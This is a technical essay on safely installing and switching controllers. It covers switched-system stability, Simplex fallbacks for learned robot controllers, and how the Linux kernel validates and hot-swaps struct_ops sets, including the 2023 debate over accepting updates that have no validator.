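Both matrices have the eigenvalues −1 ± 31.6*i*. The −1 means the state spirals inwards, and the 31.6 means it circles the target about five times a second. Under controller 1 the spiral is about 3.16 times as tall as it is wide, and under controller 2 the proportions are reversed.

The state would settle under either controller alone, but it moves away from the target if controller 2 acts whenever *x*₁ and *x*₂ have the same sign and controller 1 acts when their signs differ. From the point (0, 1), controller 2 carries the state outwards along its wide spiral to (3.01, 0) in a twentieth of a second. Controller 1 then carries it along its tall spiral to (0, −9.05). The distance from the target triples with every quarter turn, and after one second it is more than four billion times its starting value.

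Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, attribute this kind of divergence to frequent switching, which adds energy faster than the system can lose it. One remedy is a minimum *dwell time* between switches. If every controller is exponentially stable, meaning that the distance from the target eventually shrinks at least as fast as a decaying exponential, a long enough dwell time always ensures convergence. In the example, *t* seconds after a switch the distance is at most √10 · e^(−*t*) times what it was at the switch. This factor falls below 1 after 1.15 seconds, so the state converges if switches are always further apart than that. The minimum could be only slightly shorter, because switching every 1.142 seconds can still increase the distance by 0.9% each time. Occasional shorter intervals do no harm if the average interval stays long enough.

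The other remedy is a *common Lyapunov function*, a single measure of energy that falls under every controller. The state then converges however often the system switches, so the two controllers above cannot have one. The TU Delft slides also state the converse, that controllers stable under every switching pattern always have such a function. Engineers usually search for a quadratic one, but failing to find it does not show that switching is unstable. The slides give another pair of matrices that is stable under any switching but has no common quadratic function.

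Tests with regular switching schedules don't guarantee stability under every schedule either. For linear systems with two state variables, convergence under every constant and every repeating schedule does imply stability under all schedules. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) concerns systems where it does not.

Switching theory is hard to apply to learned controllers. The dwell-time result requires each controller to be stable on its own. Engineers have rarely proved this for a network, and they would have to prove it again after every update. A dwell time can also conflict with the safety theorem. If the learned controller had to keep running for at least 1.2 seconds, the module couldn't switch to the fallback if the cart needed to brake sooner. A minimum time should therefore apply only to the fallback.

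The safety theorem holds even for the diverging pair. In this example, controller 2 is the fallback, and its recoverable set is the ellipse *x*₁² + 10*x*₂² ≤ 1. From (0, 0.1), the bad switching pattern would take the state to (0.30, 0) and then towards (0, −0.91), well outside the ellipse. A module that decides every millisecond returns control to the fallback before the state crosses the edge. The theorem guarantees that the state stays inside the ellipse under any pattern of learned commands, but not that it ever settles at the target.

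*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) calls stability a necessary condition for safety. This is too strong if safety means only that the robot stays out of forbidden states, since a robot could weave down a corridor forever without touching a wall. Stability is still worth having because few people would want a robot to move that way.

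Frequent switching also wears out motors and brakes. At ten switches a second, a brake valve rated for a million operations would last about 28 hours. Hobbs and colleagues add that passengers find sudden interventions unpleasant.

### When to give control back

Under the decision rule used so far, the learned controller regains control as soon as one of its commands passes the test. Hobbs and colleagues call this an *unlatched* design. In a *latched* design, the fallback stays in control until a separate release condition holds. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the fallback in traditional Simplex kept control permanently.

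The cart in the previous section stopped 0.376 metres from the wall because the fallback kept braking, as a latched one would. If the network keeps commanding full acceleration, an unlatched module brakes only until the cart has slowed to 1.8 m/s. At that speed the cart could recover from another tenth of a second of acceleration, so the module allows it. The same thing happens at 0.1 m/s, and the cart ends up less than 3 centimetres from the wall, which satisfies the theorem but is closer than anyone would choose.

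A sensible return rule has several conditions:

1. **The next learned command passes the ordinary test.** This is the only condition that the safety theorem needs. Phan and colleagues express it as a requirement that the conditions for takeover and return never hold together.
2. **The plant has some margin.** If the threshold for return is stricter than the one for takeover, a small disturbance won't reverse the switch immediately.
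3. **The fallback has been in control for a minimum time.** Jäger and colleagues combine this with a check on the predicted next state. It limits how often the system switches, though without a stability proof for the network it doesn't guarantee convergence.
4. **The cause of the takeover is gone.** If a sensor failed or the network stopped responding, a safe position doesn't show that anyone has repaired it. A restarted network also needs time to rebuild its memory from live inputs.

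A result in *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1993) suggests another test for controllers with known Lyapunov functions, though few learned controllers have one. The system records the value of a controller's Lyapunov function when it switches away from that controller, and switches back only when the value is lower. If the system applies this rule to every controller, switching preserves stability in Branicky's sense, meaning that a state that starts close enough to the target stays close to it. In the diverging example, the value for controller 1 is about 90 times higher at its first return than when the system switched away from it, so the test would block that return.

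Some decisions are better left to people. Hobbs and colleagues mention designs in which an operator assesses the problem before returning control, or supervises a reset of the computer first. After a hot swap, engineers must also choose which learned controller to return to. If the new network caused the takeover and the old one is still in memory, the old one is usually the better choice. The safety theorem covers both, so engineers can choose on performance alone.

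### When the robot never leaves its fallback

A strict return rule can leave the robot stuck. Suppose the cart has stopped 0.376 metres from the wall, and the rule requires 2 metres of spare room. The fallback can only brake, so the cart stays where it is until someone moves it. To avoid this, the fallback needs a way, such as reversing slowly, to reach a state from which the learned controller may resume.

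A bad network can cause the same outcome under any return rule if the module has to reject every command the network outputs. The theorem therefore reassures engineers about the safety of a new network without showing that installing it would be worthwhile.

Engineers have to measure usefulness separately. Hobbs and colleagues suggest measuring how long the fallback is in control, which lets engineers compare an update with the version it replaced. At ten decisions a second, ten minutes of driving involves 6,000 decisions. If the fallback made 30 of them under the old network and 2,400 under the new one on the same route, the system should probably go back to the old network without waiting for a person. But a network that drives safely in circles would never trigger the fallback, so engineers also need to measure performance on the task itself, such as parcels delivered per hour.

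Staying on the fallback for a long time can also become unsafe. A drone that hovers whenever its network fails is safe only until its battery runs out, and a proof that leaves out the battery won't show this. In one spacecraft example, Hobbs and colleagues include the remaining fuel in the state and require that it never run out. The safe waiting orbits they propose need no thrust.

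## How the Linux kernel validates a complete set before installing it

The Linux kernel has a set-level validator for some of the components that people can replace while it runs. Its developers publish the source code and messages explaining each change, so anyone can follow an update from the first check to when it takes effect. These records are good evidence of what the kernel does and which faults its developers wanted to prevent, but not of how many bad updates the checks have stopped.

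### TCP congestion control is a replaceable controller

TCP is the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic. A sender can't directly observe how busy the network is, so it limits the number of packets it has in transit. This limit is the *congestion window*. The sender raises it as acknowledgements arrive and lowers it when packets go missing, following a rule called a *congestion control algorithm*. The algorithm is a controller in the sense used so far. It observes acknowledgements and losses and acts by setting the window, and its plant is the network.

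Linux describes each algorithm with a *structure*, a fixed list of fields. A few fields contain plain values, such as the algorithm's name. Most contain functions that the kernel calls at particular moments, and four of these matter here:

- ssthresh runs after a loss and returns the window size above which the sender should grow more cautiously. In Reno, the algorithm built into the kernel, this is half the current window, with a minimum of two packets.
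- undo_cwnd restores the earlier window if the loss turns out to be a false alarm.
- cong_avoid raises the window as acknowledgements arrive.
- cong_control is an alternative to cong_avoid that takes over the whole calculation, including how fast to send.

The struct_ops mechanism lets someone supply these functions as eBPF programs.

### From separate programs to a checked set

An update goes through these steps:

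1. **Checking each program.** The loader, an ordinary program outside the kernel, submits each eBPF program along with the field it is meant for. The verifier checks it for that field.
2. **Creating a container.** The loader creates a *map*, a table in kernel memory, with room for one structure of the type that the running kernel uses.
3. **Copying the fields.** The loader writes its structure to the map, and the kernel goes through the fields one at a time. A member hook, which is a function supplied by the TCP code, checks and copies the fields that need special treatment.
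4. **Validating the whole.** The kernel passes the finished structure to TCP's validate callback, which accepts or rejects it.
5. **Installing it.** The kernel marks an accepted structure as ready, but TCP doesn't use it yet. It becomes available when someone creates a *link*, a kernel object that keeps the structure registered, or switches an existing link to it.

The original 2020 commit message for the Linux kernel's *bpf_struct_ops.c* describes a shorter procedure in which writing the structure also registered it. Developers added the separate link in 2023.

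The first step checks more than memory safety. In the Linux kernel's TCP code, a program may read all of a connection's state but write to only ten parts of it, including the window and a small private memory area. Some rules apply only to certain functions. For example, the verifier doesn't let the release function, which runs when a connection stops using an algorithm, change the connection's settings, because that could allocate new resources while the algorithm is being retired.

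The member hook does much less, rejecting only unknown flags and unusable names. For a function field, the kernel itself confirms that the verifier checked the program for that field, so a program verified for ssthresh cannot fill the cong_avoid field.

Once the structure is ready, the kernel rejects further writes to it, so it can't change between checking and installation. A fingerprint guards against such changes for files. But the programs can also read data from other maps, which the kernel doesn't freeze automatically. If a learned algorithm kept its weights in such a map, someone could change them after validation without triggering another check.

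### A rule about two fields at once

The validator for TCP, in the Linux kernel's *tcp cong* source file, is a single condition:

ssthresh AND undo_cwnd AND (cong_avoid OR cong_control)

Each name stands for "this field contains a function". If the condition is false, the kernel logs an error and rejects the structure.

The part in brackets is why it helps to check the whole structure. A rule for a single field can only make that field required or optional. If cong_avoid is required, the kernel rejects a valid algorithm that supplies only cong_control. If both are optional, it accepts an algorithm that supplies neither and so never sets its window in response to acknowledgements. The validator accepts only three of the 16 possible combinations of the four fields being present or absent. A rule that covers several fields is easier to write and maintain in a function that runs once on the finished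 structure, although a programmer could also put it in the member hook, which receives a pointer to the whole incoming structure.

A sample file in eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_STRUCT_OPS* shows how valid programs can form an invalid set. It defines two structures for an algorithm designed for data centres. One has seven programs and meets the TCP validator's condition. The other, dctcp_nouse, reuses two of those programs but has none of the four fields in the condition. The TCP validator would therefore reject dctcp_nouse, even though both of its programs can pass the verifier.

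The validator checks that functions are present, but not how well they work. An empty cong_avoid would pass, but a connection using it would never grow its window beyond the initial size, which is normally ten packets in Linux. With 1,460 bytes of data per packet and a round trip of 100 milliseconds, the connection could send at most about 1.2 megabits per second, however fast the network was. Linux gives a new connection Reno if it can't obtain the default algorithm. But unlike Simplex, Linux has no decision module that watches a running algorithm and switches to Reno when that algorithm performs badly.

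### Replacing one set with another

Replacing a BPF TCP congestion control algorithm was awkward before March 2023, according to Lau in *Merge branch 'Transit between BPF TCP congestion controls.'* An administrator could register the new version under a different name and move connections to it, or unregister the old version and then register the new one under the same name. With the second method, a program that requested the algorithm between the two steps would get an error.

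Kui-Feng Lee solved this with a patch series that went through twelve versions in about five weeks. The core patch, by Lee (2023), in *bpf*, lets someone switch an existing link to a new structure. The kernel first confirms that the new structure is ready. It then takes a lock, so that only one such update runs at a time, checks that both structures describe the same kind of component, and calls TCP's own update function. The kernel points the link at the new structure only if that call succeeds. If any step fails, the link still points to the old one.

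The caller can also name the structure it expects to replace. Suppose version 1 is running and an engineer has prepared version 2, but a colleague replaces version 1 with an emergency fix before the engineer installs it. If the engineer's request names version 1 as the structure to replace, the kernel refuses the request because version 1 is no longer installed. This condition is optional, and without it version 2 would overwrite the fix, possibly without either person noticing.

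TCP's update function requires the new algorithm to have the same name as the old one. It adds the new entry to the list of algorithms before removing the old one, so a program looking up that name always finds a version. The swap is atomic only in this sense, because both versions can remain in use for a long time afterwards. Open connections keep the old algorithm. The update also leaves the system's default setting unchanged, so if the old version was the default, new connections that rely on the default still get it until an administrator sets the default again.

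When an open connection changes its algorithm, the kernel sets the old algorithm's private memory to zero, because the contents are meaningful only to the algorithm that wrote them. It then runs the new algorithm's start-up function. The kernel can safely keep the congestion window because it is a count of packets under every algorithm.

The kernel waits until no processor can still be running an old algorithm's code before it frees the memory. This is necessary because an algorithm's start-up function may switch its connection to a different algorithm, which can remove the last reference to the first one while its code is still running. If the kernel freed that code immediately, the processor would be executing memory that the kernel might already have reused.

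### Moving the check to the moment of writing

By early 2024, the kernel could put a structure into service with or without a link. If the structure used a link, the kernel validated it when the loader wrote it, and TCP's update function validated it again during a replacement. If it didn't, only TCP's registration function checked the whole structure.

The February patch *bpf, net* (Lee, 2024) made the kernel run the validator whenever a loader writes a structure, with or without a link, if that kind of component has a validator. Lee then removed the repeated check from TCP's update function, since a structure had to pass validation before reaching it. Lee kept the check in the registration function because other kernel code calls that function directly, bypassing struct_ops. Designers of similar systems should look for such direct calls before removing a check that seems redundant.

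The kernel can check the TCP condition early because the result depends only on the structure, which nobody can change afterwards. The old algorithm could be removed at any time, so the update function still checks that it is installed when making the swap, while holding a lock. Likewise, engineers can check in advance that a new fallback for the cart comes with a proof, but the system has to check at the moment of the swap that the cart is inside the new fallback's recoverable set.

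### Why the scheduler could not be swapped this way

sched_ext is the Linux mechanism for supplying a scheduler as a set of eBPF programs. While it was still a proposal, Vernet (2023), in *Update and document struct_ops*, explained that it would not be able to support atomic updates. One reason was that a swap can collide with sysrq, a key combination that sends emergency commands directly to the kernel and that a user can press to remove a faulty scheduler. The other was that the kernel has to take tasks through several states to move them safely between schedulers.

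TCP avoids the second problem by letting each connection keep its old algorithm. Two independent schedulers can't divide a machine's tasks so easily, because they would compete for the same processors. Waiting tasks may also be in queues that only the old scheduler's programs can empty. The kernel has to move every task from the old scheduler to the new one, which takes many steps rather than one pointer change, and the new scheduler's start-up functions may return an error partway through.

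Vernet's patches let sched_ext use links only to remove a scheduler automatically when the application that loaded it exits or crashes, not to update one atomically. To change schedulers, an administrator removes the old one and then loads the new one, and the kernel's default scheduler runs the tasks in between. A learned controller that can't be exchanged in one step could be replaced the same way, with the verified fallback controlling the robot until the new controller is ready.

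### Testing a display configuration without applying it

The part of Linux that drives screens uses a related method named *atomic mode setting*. A program submits all its changes to the display configuration, including resolutions, refresh rates and which image goes where, in one request. The graphics driver checks the complete configuration that would result and accepts or rejects it as a whole. The program can also mark the request as a test, in which case the kernel runs the check and returns the answer without changing the screens.

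The driver has to consider resources that the screens share. Suppose the display hardware can read 5 gigabytes per second from memory. A screen of 3840 by 2160 pixels, with four bytes per pixel and 60 refreshes per second, needs about 2 gigabytes per second. Two of these screens fit within the limit, but three need almost 6 gigabytes per second. Each screen is acceptable on its own, so the driver can find the problem only by adding up the bandwidth for the whole configuration. A desktop program can test several arrangements and apply the first one that passes. The kernel repeats the check when the program applies the arrangement, because something may have changed since the test.

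Display hardware suits this approach because its limits are mostly fixed and the driver's developers know them. A check can therefore give a reliable answer without changing what the screen shows.

### Old and new values in the same calculation

Replacing a set in one step does not help a calculation that has already started with the old values. In *Xkernel*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) address this problem for numeric constants in the kernel, such as batch sizes and time limits. Changing these constants normally means rebuilding part of the kernel, but their system can change them while the kernel runs.

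A kernel function might remove 32 requests from a queue and then subtract the batch size from a counter. If someone changes the batch size from 32 to 128 between the two steps, the counter ends up 96 too low, although the function would have worked if either value had stayed fixed. Chen and colleagues examined 145 constants that developers had turned into ordinary runtime settings and found that 20 of the conversions had led to bugs, largely because one part of the kernel could write a value while another was reading it.

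For each constant, Xkernel works out in advance a *safe span*, the stretch of code from where the constant enters a calculation to the last instruction that uses anything calculated from it. The new value takes effect only when execution is outside the span. If several threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) must use the same value, Xkernel counts the threads inside any span and waits for the count to reach zero. If this takes too long, it reports a failure and keeps the old value.

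Xkernel supported 139 of the 140 constants tested. The median safe span was ten instructions long, and the longest was about 8,000. Changes that only had to be consistent within each thread took less than 10 milliseconds in the four cases tested. A change that had to be consistent across 16 threads took 144 milliseconds in a controlled test. The safe spans mainly follow the flow of data, so if the kernel starts emptying a queue after comparing its length with the constant, the emptying may continue outside the span. Chen and colleagues consider following data sufficient for most of these constants but allow for a broader analysis.

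Xkernel can also change several constants as a group. For example, three constants together determine when one TCP algorithm ends its initial period of fast growth, and a user can load new values for all three in a single transaction. No constant can belong to two active transactions, so they can't set conflicting values.

The robot could have the same problem if one thread scales camera images and another feeds them to the network. Even if both parts of the set switch at the same instant, an image scaled by the old version may still be waiting when the new network takes over. The system has to discard such images or let the old network process them before it switches.

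### Configure first, attach last

The order of installation matters for monitors too. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) presents BPFence, which compiles security policies into eBPF programs that watch for suspicious sequences of events. For example, a policy can kill a process that tries to start a program after reading a private login key and then connecting to another machine.

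These programs begin intercepting events as soon as BPFence attaches them. If it attached a policy before filling in the list of processes to watch, the policy would briefly apply to every process on the machine and might kill some of them. BPFence therefore loads the programs and fills in the list before attaching them. When it reloads a policy, it copies the list to the new programs before detaching the old ones, so an unconfigured monitor is never active. It also does not start if the user has allocated less memory than the compiled policy requires.

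Galletta proves that the monitor design follows the policy's meaning, but the proof assumes that a reload never exposes a half-configured monitor. That depends on the order of attachment, which is part of the implementation. The theorem for the cart similarly assumes that the cart's decision module always has the right settings. Unlike an unconfigured BPFence monitor, which is too strict, an unconfigured decision module could be too permissive. If its takeover distance were zero until someone loaded the real value, the module would let the cart drive into the wall. Engineers should load and confirm the settings before connecting the module to the motors.

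### What carries over to learned controllers

The kernel's completeness check can be applied directly to the robot. A validator could require weights, input scaling and output limits. It could also have an either-or rule like TCP's, under which a network must either keep no internal memory or include instructions for initializing its memory. These checks are quick and don't depend on where the robot is.

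**Compatibility** can also be checked for learned controllers, but this takes more work. The kernel fixes the meaning of each field, so the window is a number of packets in every TCP algorithm. The meaning of a neural network's inputs depends on its training, and the weights alone don't show whether it was trained on metres or kilometres. Engineers have to record the units in the set before a validator can compare them, much as BPFence's compiler records how much memory a policy needs.

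A validator can also check the set against the assumptions in the safety proof. The cart's proof assumed acceleration of at most 3 m/s². If the limit were 4 m/s², the fallback would have to take over at 11.84 metres instead of 11.62 when the cart is moving at 10 m/s. The validator should reject a set with the higher limit unless it includes a new proof and new thresholds.

**Atomic replacement** also works on the robot, because it can switch a single reference to the new set between two decisions. The weights need the same write protection as a struct_ops structure, so that nobody can alter the set after validation.

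Keeping the old version on failure works as well for a robot as for Linux if the failure occurs before the switch. But if the new network fails after it has started controlling the robot, restoring the old one doesn't undo what has happened. The old network may take over in a place or at a speed that it would never have reached by itself. The update request should also name the version it is meant to replace, especially if several people or automatic training systems can install updates.

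The kernel's approach does not carry over completely, because checking the files cannot establish that the controller is safe. The cart in the earlier example stopped short of the wall with good brakes and hit it with weak ones, although the network, scaling and decision module were the same both times. A deterministic check that reads only those files must give the same answer in both cases, so it either accepts a controller that crashes with weak brakes or rejects one that is safe with good brakes.

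Kernel developers face the same difficulty when a component's effect depends on its surroundings. Chen and colleagues raised one storage constant from 32 to 128 and made writing to a hard disk 54 times faster in a test designed to benefit from grouping requests. Lowering the same constant to 1 raised throughput by a factor of 1.2 for a database workload on a solid-state drive. Chen and colleagues set no general bounds on new values beyond the processor's limits, and leave users to write range checks for their own equipment.

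A validator could take a model of the plant as an input and try to prove, before installation, that the new controller is safe in that model. The proof would be only as reliable as the model. The eBPF verifier also depends on a model, the rules for what each processor instruction does, but those rules are far more dependable than an assumption that a factory floor's grip stays the same.

The robot can at least compare the model with recent measurements. Suppose the update set records that its proof assumes the robot can brake at 5 m/s², but the robot measured 4 m/s² when it last braked fully. The system should refuse the swap and also stop the robot, because the old set relies on the same assumption. If the measurement is 5 m/s², the swap can go ahead, but the robot may still brake less effectively later if the floor gets wet.

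## Whether an update should be accepted when no validator exists

TCP has a set-level validator because its developers wrote one. Some other parts of Linux that people can replace through struct_ops have no validator, so the kernel must either install a set that it hasn't checked as a whole or refuse one that may be good. Until August 2023, the kernel refused such a set if a link was to manage it. It has accepted such sets since then, and the developers who made the change argued about it on a public mailing list.

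### What the August 2023 patch changed

The developers of a replaceable component give the kernel a table of functions to call during an update. The *validate* function checks a finished structure as a whole. The *registration* function puts a structure into service for the first time, and the *update* function replaces one that is already in service.

When hot swaps arrived in March 2023, Lee's patch allowed links only for components that had both validate and update functions. The kernel enforced this as soon as a loader requested a container, so developers who had left out either one would discover the problem the first time they tried to use a link.

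Vernet removed the requirement that a component have a `validate` function. The kernel now runs `validate` if the component has one, and otherwise treats the structure as valid (a *default-accept* rule). If the component has no `update` function, the kernel rejects any attempt to replace a structure through its link (a *default-refuse* rule).

Vernet wanted sched_ext to use links for removing a crashed application's scheduler, even though sched_ext could not support atomic updates. Under the old rule, its developers had to write an update function that only reported that updates were impossible.

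### The argument between Vernet and Lau

Stanislav Fomichev, another kernel developer, asked why the patch wasn't part of the sched_ext proposal, since nothing in the kernel needed it. Vernet replied that the proposal already defined both functions and would work either way. The question was therefore which rule would be better for components not yet written.

Vernet argued that the kernel should have a sensible default. Vernet considered forgetting to write a necessary validator the same kind of bug as writing one that overlooks an unusual case, and the old rule prevented only the first.

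Martin KaFai Lau, who maintains this part of the kernel, agreed to make `update` optional but wanted to keep `validate` compulsory. Lau pointed out that some components check whether each function exists before calling it, but future ones might assume that certain functions are always present. In those components, an incomplete set of functions could make the kernel call one that isn't there. Lau also warned that once the requirement was gone, "there is no turning back".

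Lau's other concern was timing. With a link, registration happens only after the structure has become unchangeable. If a missing function is found only then, the loader can no longer correct the mistake and is left with an unusable structure. Lau said this was why validate was a separate function.

Vernet questioned whether the change was irreversible, because the table of functions is internal to the kernel and users never see it. Lau answered that users would notice if one version of Linux accepted a structure and a later version refused it. But Lau conceded that the requirement looked bureaucratic, and wondered whether developers with nothing to check would rather write an empty validate function than learn how all the steps fit together. Lau didn't insist on the requirement, asked for better documentation, and applied Vernet's patches on 15 August, five days after the discussion began.

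Lee, by contrast, worried more about a missing update, because a developer might spend a long time working out why replacements kept failing. Lee treated a missing validate as one that always succeeds, which would save some developers a little work. Lee thought checking for the functions at the start was better than relying on documentation, but approved the patch anyway.

Vernet was right that both kinds of bug let through the same bad sets, but a missing validator is easier to find. A program can detect one by looking at a single entry in a table, whereas no program can list the conditions that a developer forgot to check. The old rule caught missing validators, though it required some empty functions.

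Lau's warning about restoring the validator requirement later applies even more now. In August 2023, TCP was the only struct_ops component in the kernel, so restoring the requirement would have required few code changes. By February 2024, loadable modules could define their own struct_ops components. Companies often maintain modules outside the main kernel, and kernel developers can't fix those that a restored requirement could break.

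### Does registration make up for a missing validator?

In the second patch of the series, which documents the table of functions, Vernet (2023) explains that a structure can pass validation and still fail to register, for example because another one is already active. Vernet writes that the kernel therefore skips validation when there is no validate function and relies on registration for the final verification.

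The first half of this is correct, because registration also depends on what else is happening on the machine. Vernet noted that separating the two steps lets a loader prepare several validated structures in advance and later switch to any of them.

The second half is less certain, partly because Lau had told developers to expect validation in newer components to happen only in validate. TCP's registration function does check the whole structure, but a developer who follows Lau's advice has no complete check in their own registration function. That is harmless if the developer also writes validate, but nobody should assume that registration functions contain a complete check.

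The other reason is that a hot swap doesn't use the registration function. In the kernel source file *bpf struct ops*, creating a link calls registration, while replacing a structure through an existing link calls update. The functions that run therefore depend on what the component has:

| The component has | First installation through a link | Replacement through the link |
|---|---|---|
| validate and update | validate, then registration | validate, then update |
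| validate only | validate, then registration | refused |
| update only | registration | update |
| neither | registration | refused |

The third row is the problem because it can let an invalid version into service. For example, a component might have two functions, *pause* and *resume*, and require a structure to have both or neither. Its developers read the documentation, put this check in the registration function and write no validator. Version 1 has both functions, but version 2 has lost *resume* by accident. Registration rejects version 2 if an administrator removes version 1 first and then installs version 2, but if the administrator swaps version 2 in through the link, the kernel calls only the update function. Unless that function repeats the check, version 2 goes into service and cannot be resumed after it pauses.

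This gap is inferred from the code, and no one has reported it as a fault. It can occur only in a component that has an update function but no validator, and that doesn't check the whole structure during an update. TCP's update function has had no such check since February 2024, because it relies on the validator. A developer who copied that function without the validator would create this gap.

The old rule made the gap less likely but didn't prevent it, since a developer could have satisfied it with an empty validator. The kernel could deal with the omission through a narrower rule that refuses any component that has `update` but not `validate`, which would have few drawbacks. Components that never support replacement, which were Vernet's reason for the patch, could still leave out both.

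The documentation still gave the same reason more than two years later, in the unchanged lines around Nirbhay Sharma's November 2025 patch, which adds descriptions of two other fields. TCP defines both functions, as did the 2023 sched_ext proposal, and io_uring defines neither, so none of the three has the risky combination. Other components could still have it, particularly those in separately maintained modules, but a developer can check any component by reading its table.

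### A component that relies on registration

io_uring is a Linux interface through which a program sends the kernel many requests, such as reading and writing files, using queues called rings. An eBPF program can now run inside the loop that processes these requests. It does so through a struct_ops structure whose single function is loop_step.

The Linux kernel's *io_uring/bpf-ops.c*, from 2026, has no validator, so its registration function does all the checking. It refuses the structure in any of these cases:

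- The ring uses one of two polling modes, or lacks a setting that the feature needs.
- The ring already has a structure installed.
- The structure has no loop_step function.

Vernet's explanation holds for io_uring, which has no update function. To change loop_step, a program must remove the old structure and register a new one, so registration checks every structure that is put into use. A validator couldn't do all of these checks in advance anyway, because another program might install a structure on the same ring after the validator had run.

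The check for loop_step is different because its result depends only on the structure. According to Lau's advice, it belongs in validate. Currently, a loader can write a structure without loop_step, and the kernel will mark it as ready. Registration then fails, and the loader has to start again with a new container. This is the unusable structure that Lau described, but the problem is minor here because there is only one function a loader could forget.

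### Missing pieces that Linux refuses

Linux developers have chosen refusal in other cases where something was missing. One such case involves *control-flow integrity*, which checks that a call through a pointer reaches a function of the expected type. To support it, each struct_ops component must supply a table of placeholder functions named cfi_stubs. The developers of sched_ext, which was still in preparation, didn't know about this new requirement and supplied no table. The kernel tried to read the table anyway and followed a null pointer.

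With the fix in *Merge branch 'Check cfi_stubs before registering a struct_ops type.'* (Lau, 2024), the kernel refuses to register a component that has no table. Lee, who wrote the fix, also wrote a test module that tries to register a component first without the table and then with it. The module loads only if the first attempt fails and the second succeeds, so the test would show if the kernel stopped rejecting components without a table. Earlier versions of the fix also checked that the table had an entry for each function, but Lee dropped that check during review, so the kernel now confirms only that the table exists.

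The second case was a security vulnerability. Some structures, including TCP's, have a field that identifies the module they belong to, and the kernel uses this field to count how many users a structure still has. In Linux builds without support for loadable modules, the type information for that field is missing, so the count goes wrong and the kernel can free memory that is still in use. According to Tenable's *CVE-2024-58060* (2025), the vulnerability is high severity and had existed since the beginning of struct_ops. The fix makes the kernel refuse to register any component that has the field when the type information is missing. This doesn't affect sched_ext, which doesn't have the field.

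Refusing components that lacked the cfi_stubs table was an easy decision, because they would have failed anyway. Refusing updates to close the security hole had a greater downside. People who run kernels without module support can no longer replace TCP's algorithm with eBPF programs, even if they had done so for years without trouble, though the developers considered such kernels uncommon. A missing validator is a harder case than either, because the sets it leaves unchecked may all be fine.

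Linux also applies different defaults to different fields of the same structure. If a component's developers add a field for a plain value and forget to write code that handles it, the kernel rejects every structure in which that field isn't zero. If they add a required function and forget to check for it, the kernel accepts structures without it. The first mistake shows up as soon as someone tries to use the field, but the second may go unnoticed until the kernel calls the missing function.

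### When accepting by default is sound

An acceptance rule is *sound* if it never accepts an update that violates the stated safety property. A default-accept rule is sound only if two conditions hold:

1. Every validator accepts only safe sets.
2. Every set without a validator is either safe anyway or has to pass a later check that would reject it if it were unsafe.

Default-refuse needs only the first condition because it never accepts a set without a validator. If the validators make mistakes, neither rule is sound, and the choice between them depends on how often each rule goes wrong.

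A component can meet the second condition by design. If its code checks that every function exists before calling it, no combination of functions can make the kernel call a missing one. Lau mentioned a proposal of this kind for file systems. No validator is needed to prevent calls to missing functions in such a design, so accepting an update by default is correct for that property. It would not be correct for a stronger property, such as never losing a file.

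A later check satisfies the condition only if every route into service passes through it. io_uring's registration function meets this requirement because it is the only route. In the pause-and-resume example, the registration function performs the same kind of check, but a hot swap bypasses it. Anyone who adds a new way to install updates should therefore look for older components that relied on the previous one.

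For a learned controller, the decision module is the obvious check after an update is accepted. A verified fallback may not make it safe for a robot to accept every update, even though the safety theorem covers any network.

That conclusion is wrong because a default-accept rule accepts an update whatever it contains. It would accept a set that changes the decision module's thresholds, or the speed scaling that the module shares with the network, which is how the cart hit the wall in the earlier example with the wrong units. Engineers could make the rule sound for the property in the theorem by restricting it to updates that contain only weights. But confirming that an update contains only weights is itself a check on the complete set, though a simple one.

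A fallback that the update can't alter limits the damage from a bad network, usually to lost working time. This limit matters when engineers compare the harm from accepting an update with the harm from refusing it.

### What refusing costs

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose engineers prepare 1,000 updates and no validator exists for 30% of them. The fault rate is 2% whether or not an update has a validator. When a validator exists, it catches 90% of the faulty updates and never rejects a good one.

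The 700 updates with validators include 14 faulty ones, of which the validators catch 12.6 on average and miss 1.4. The 300 without validators include 6 faulty updates and 294 good ones. Accepting all 300 therefore brings the total number of faulty updates installed to 7.4 on average, while refusing them keeps it at 1.4 but blocks the 294 good ones.

If 2% of updates without validators are faulty, refusing them all blocks 49 good updates for every faulty one. Refusal is then the better rule if a faulty update does more than 49 times as much harm as losing or delaying a good one. This ratio depends only on the fault rate among these updates, so it would fall to 19 at a rate of 5% and rise to 199 at 0.5%. Engineers rarely know the rate. Updates without validators might be safer than average because they are simple, or riskier because the component is new and nobody has had time to write a validator.

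The best-known argument for refusal is in Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which recommends *fail-safe defaults*, under which a computer denies access unless someone has explicitly granted it. They argued that people then notice mistakes, because anyone who can't open a file they need will complain, whereas nobody complains about having access to a file they shouldn't see. The same argument applies to updates. The owners of 294 blocked updates will ask what happened within a day or so, and someone can then write the missing validators. The six faulty updates might run for months before the conditions that trigger their faults occur.

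The argument for refusal is weaker when an update repairs a fault. Suppose one in ten of the blocked updates fixes a fault in the running version. Refusal then leaves about 29 existing faults in service while keeping out six new ones. If all faults are equally serious, refusal does more harm than good when more than about one in 49 blocked updates is a repair.

Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines, lets administrators make a similar decision. It can send each proposed change to a separate checking service, and a setting called the failure policy determines what happens if the service doesn't respond. "Fail" rejects the change and "Ignore" lets it through. The default was "Ignore" in an early version and is now "Fail". Here the validator exists but is unavailable, and the risks are the same. If the checking service runs on the machines Kubernetes manages and crashes,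 "Fail" can block the change needed to restart it. Administrators can avoid this by exempting the checking service from its own checks.

A verified fallback reduces the harm from both kinds of mistake. If a faulty network only makes the robot stop until someone restores the old version, the harm might be ten times that of a delayed update. That is well below the ratio of 49, so accepting the update would be reasonable. Without a fallback, the same fault could cause a crash, and refusing the update would clearly be better. The fallback also helps when the system has refused an urgent repair, because the robot can stand still or drive slowly under the fallback until engineers have checked the repair. If one update goes to many machines at once, as in the outages at Google Cloud and Cloudflare, the balance changes again because a single fault can do more harm than hundreds of delays.

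### Requiring an explicit exemption

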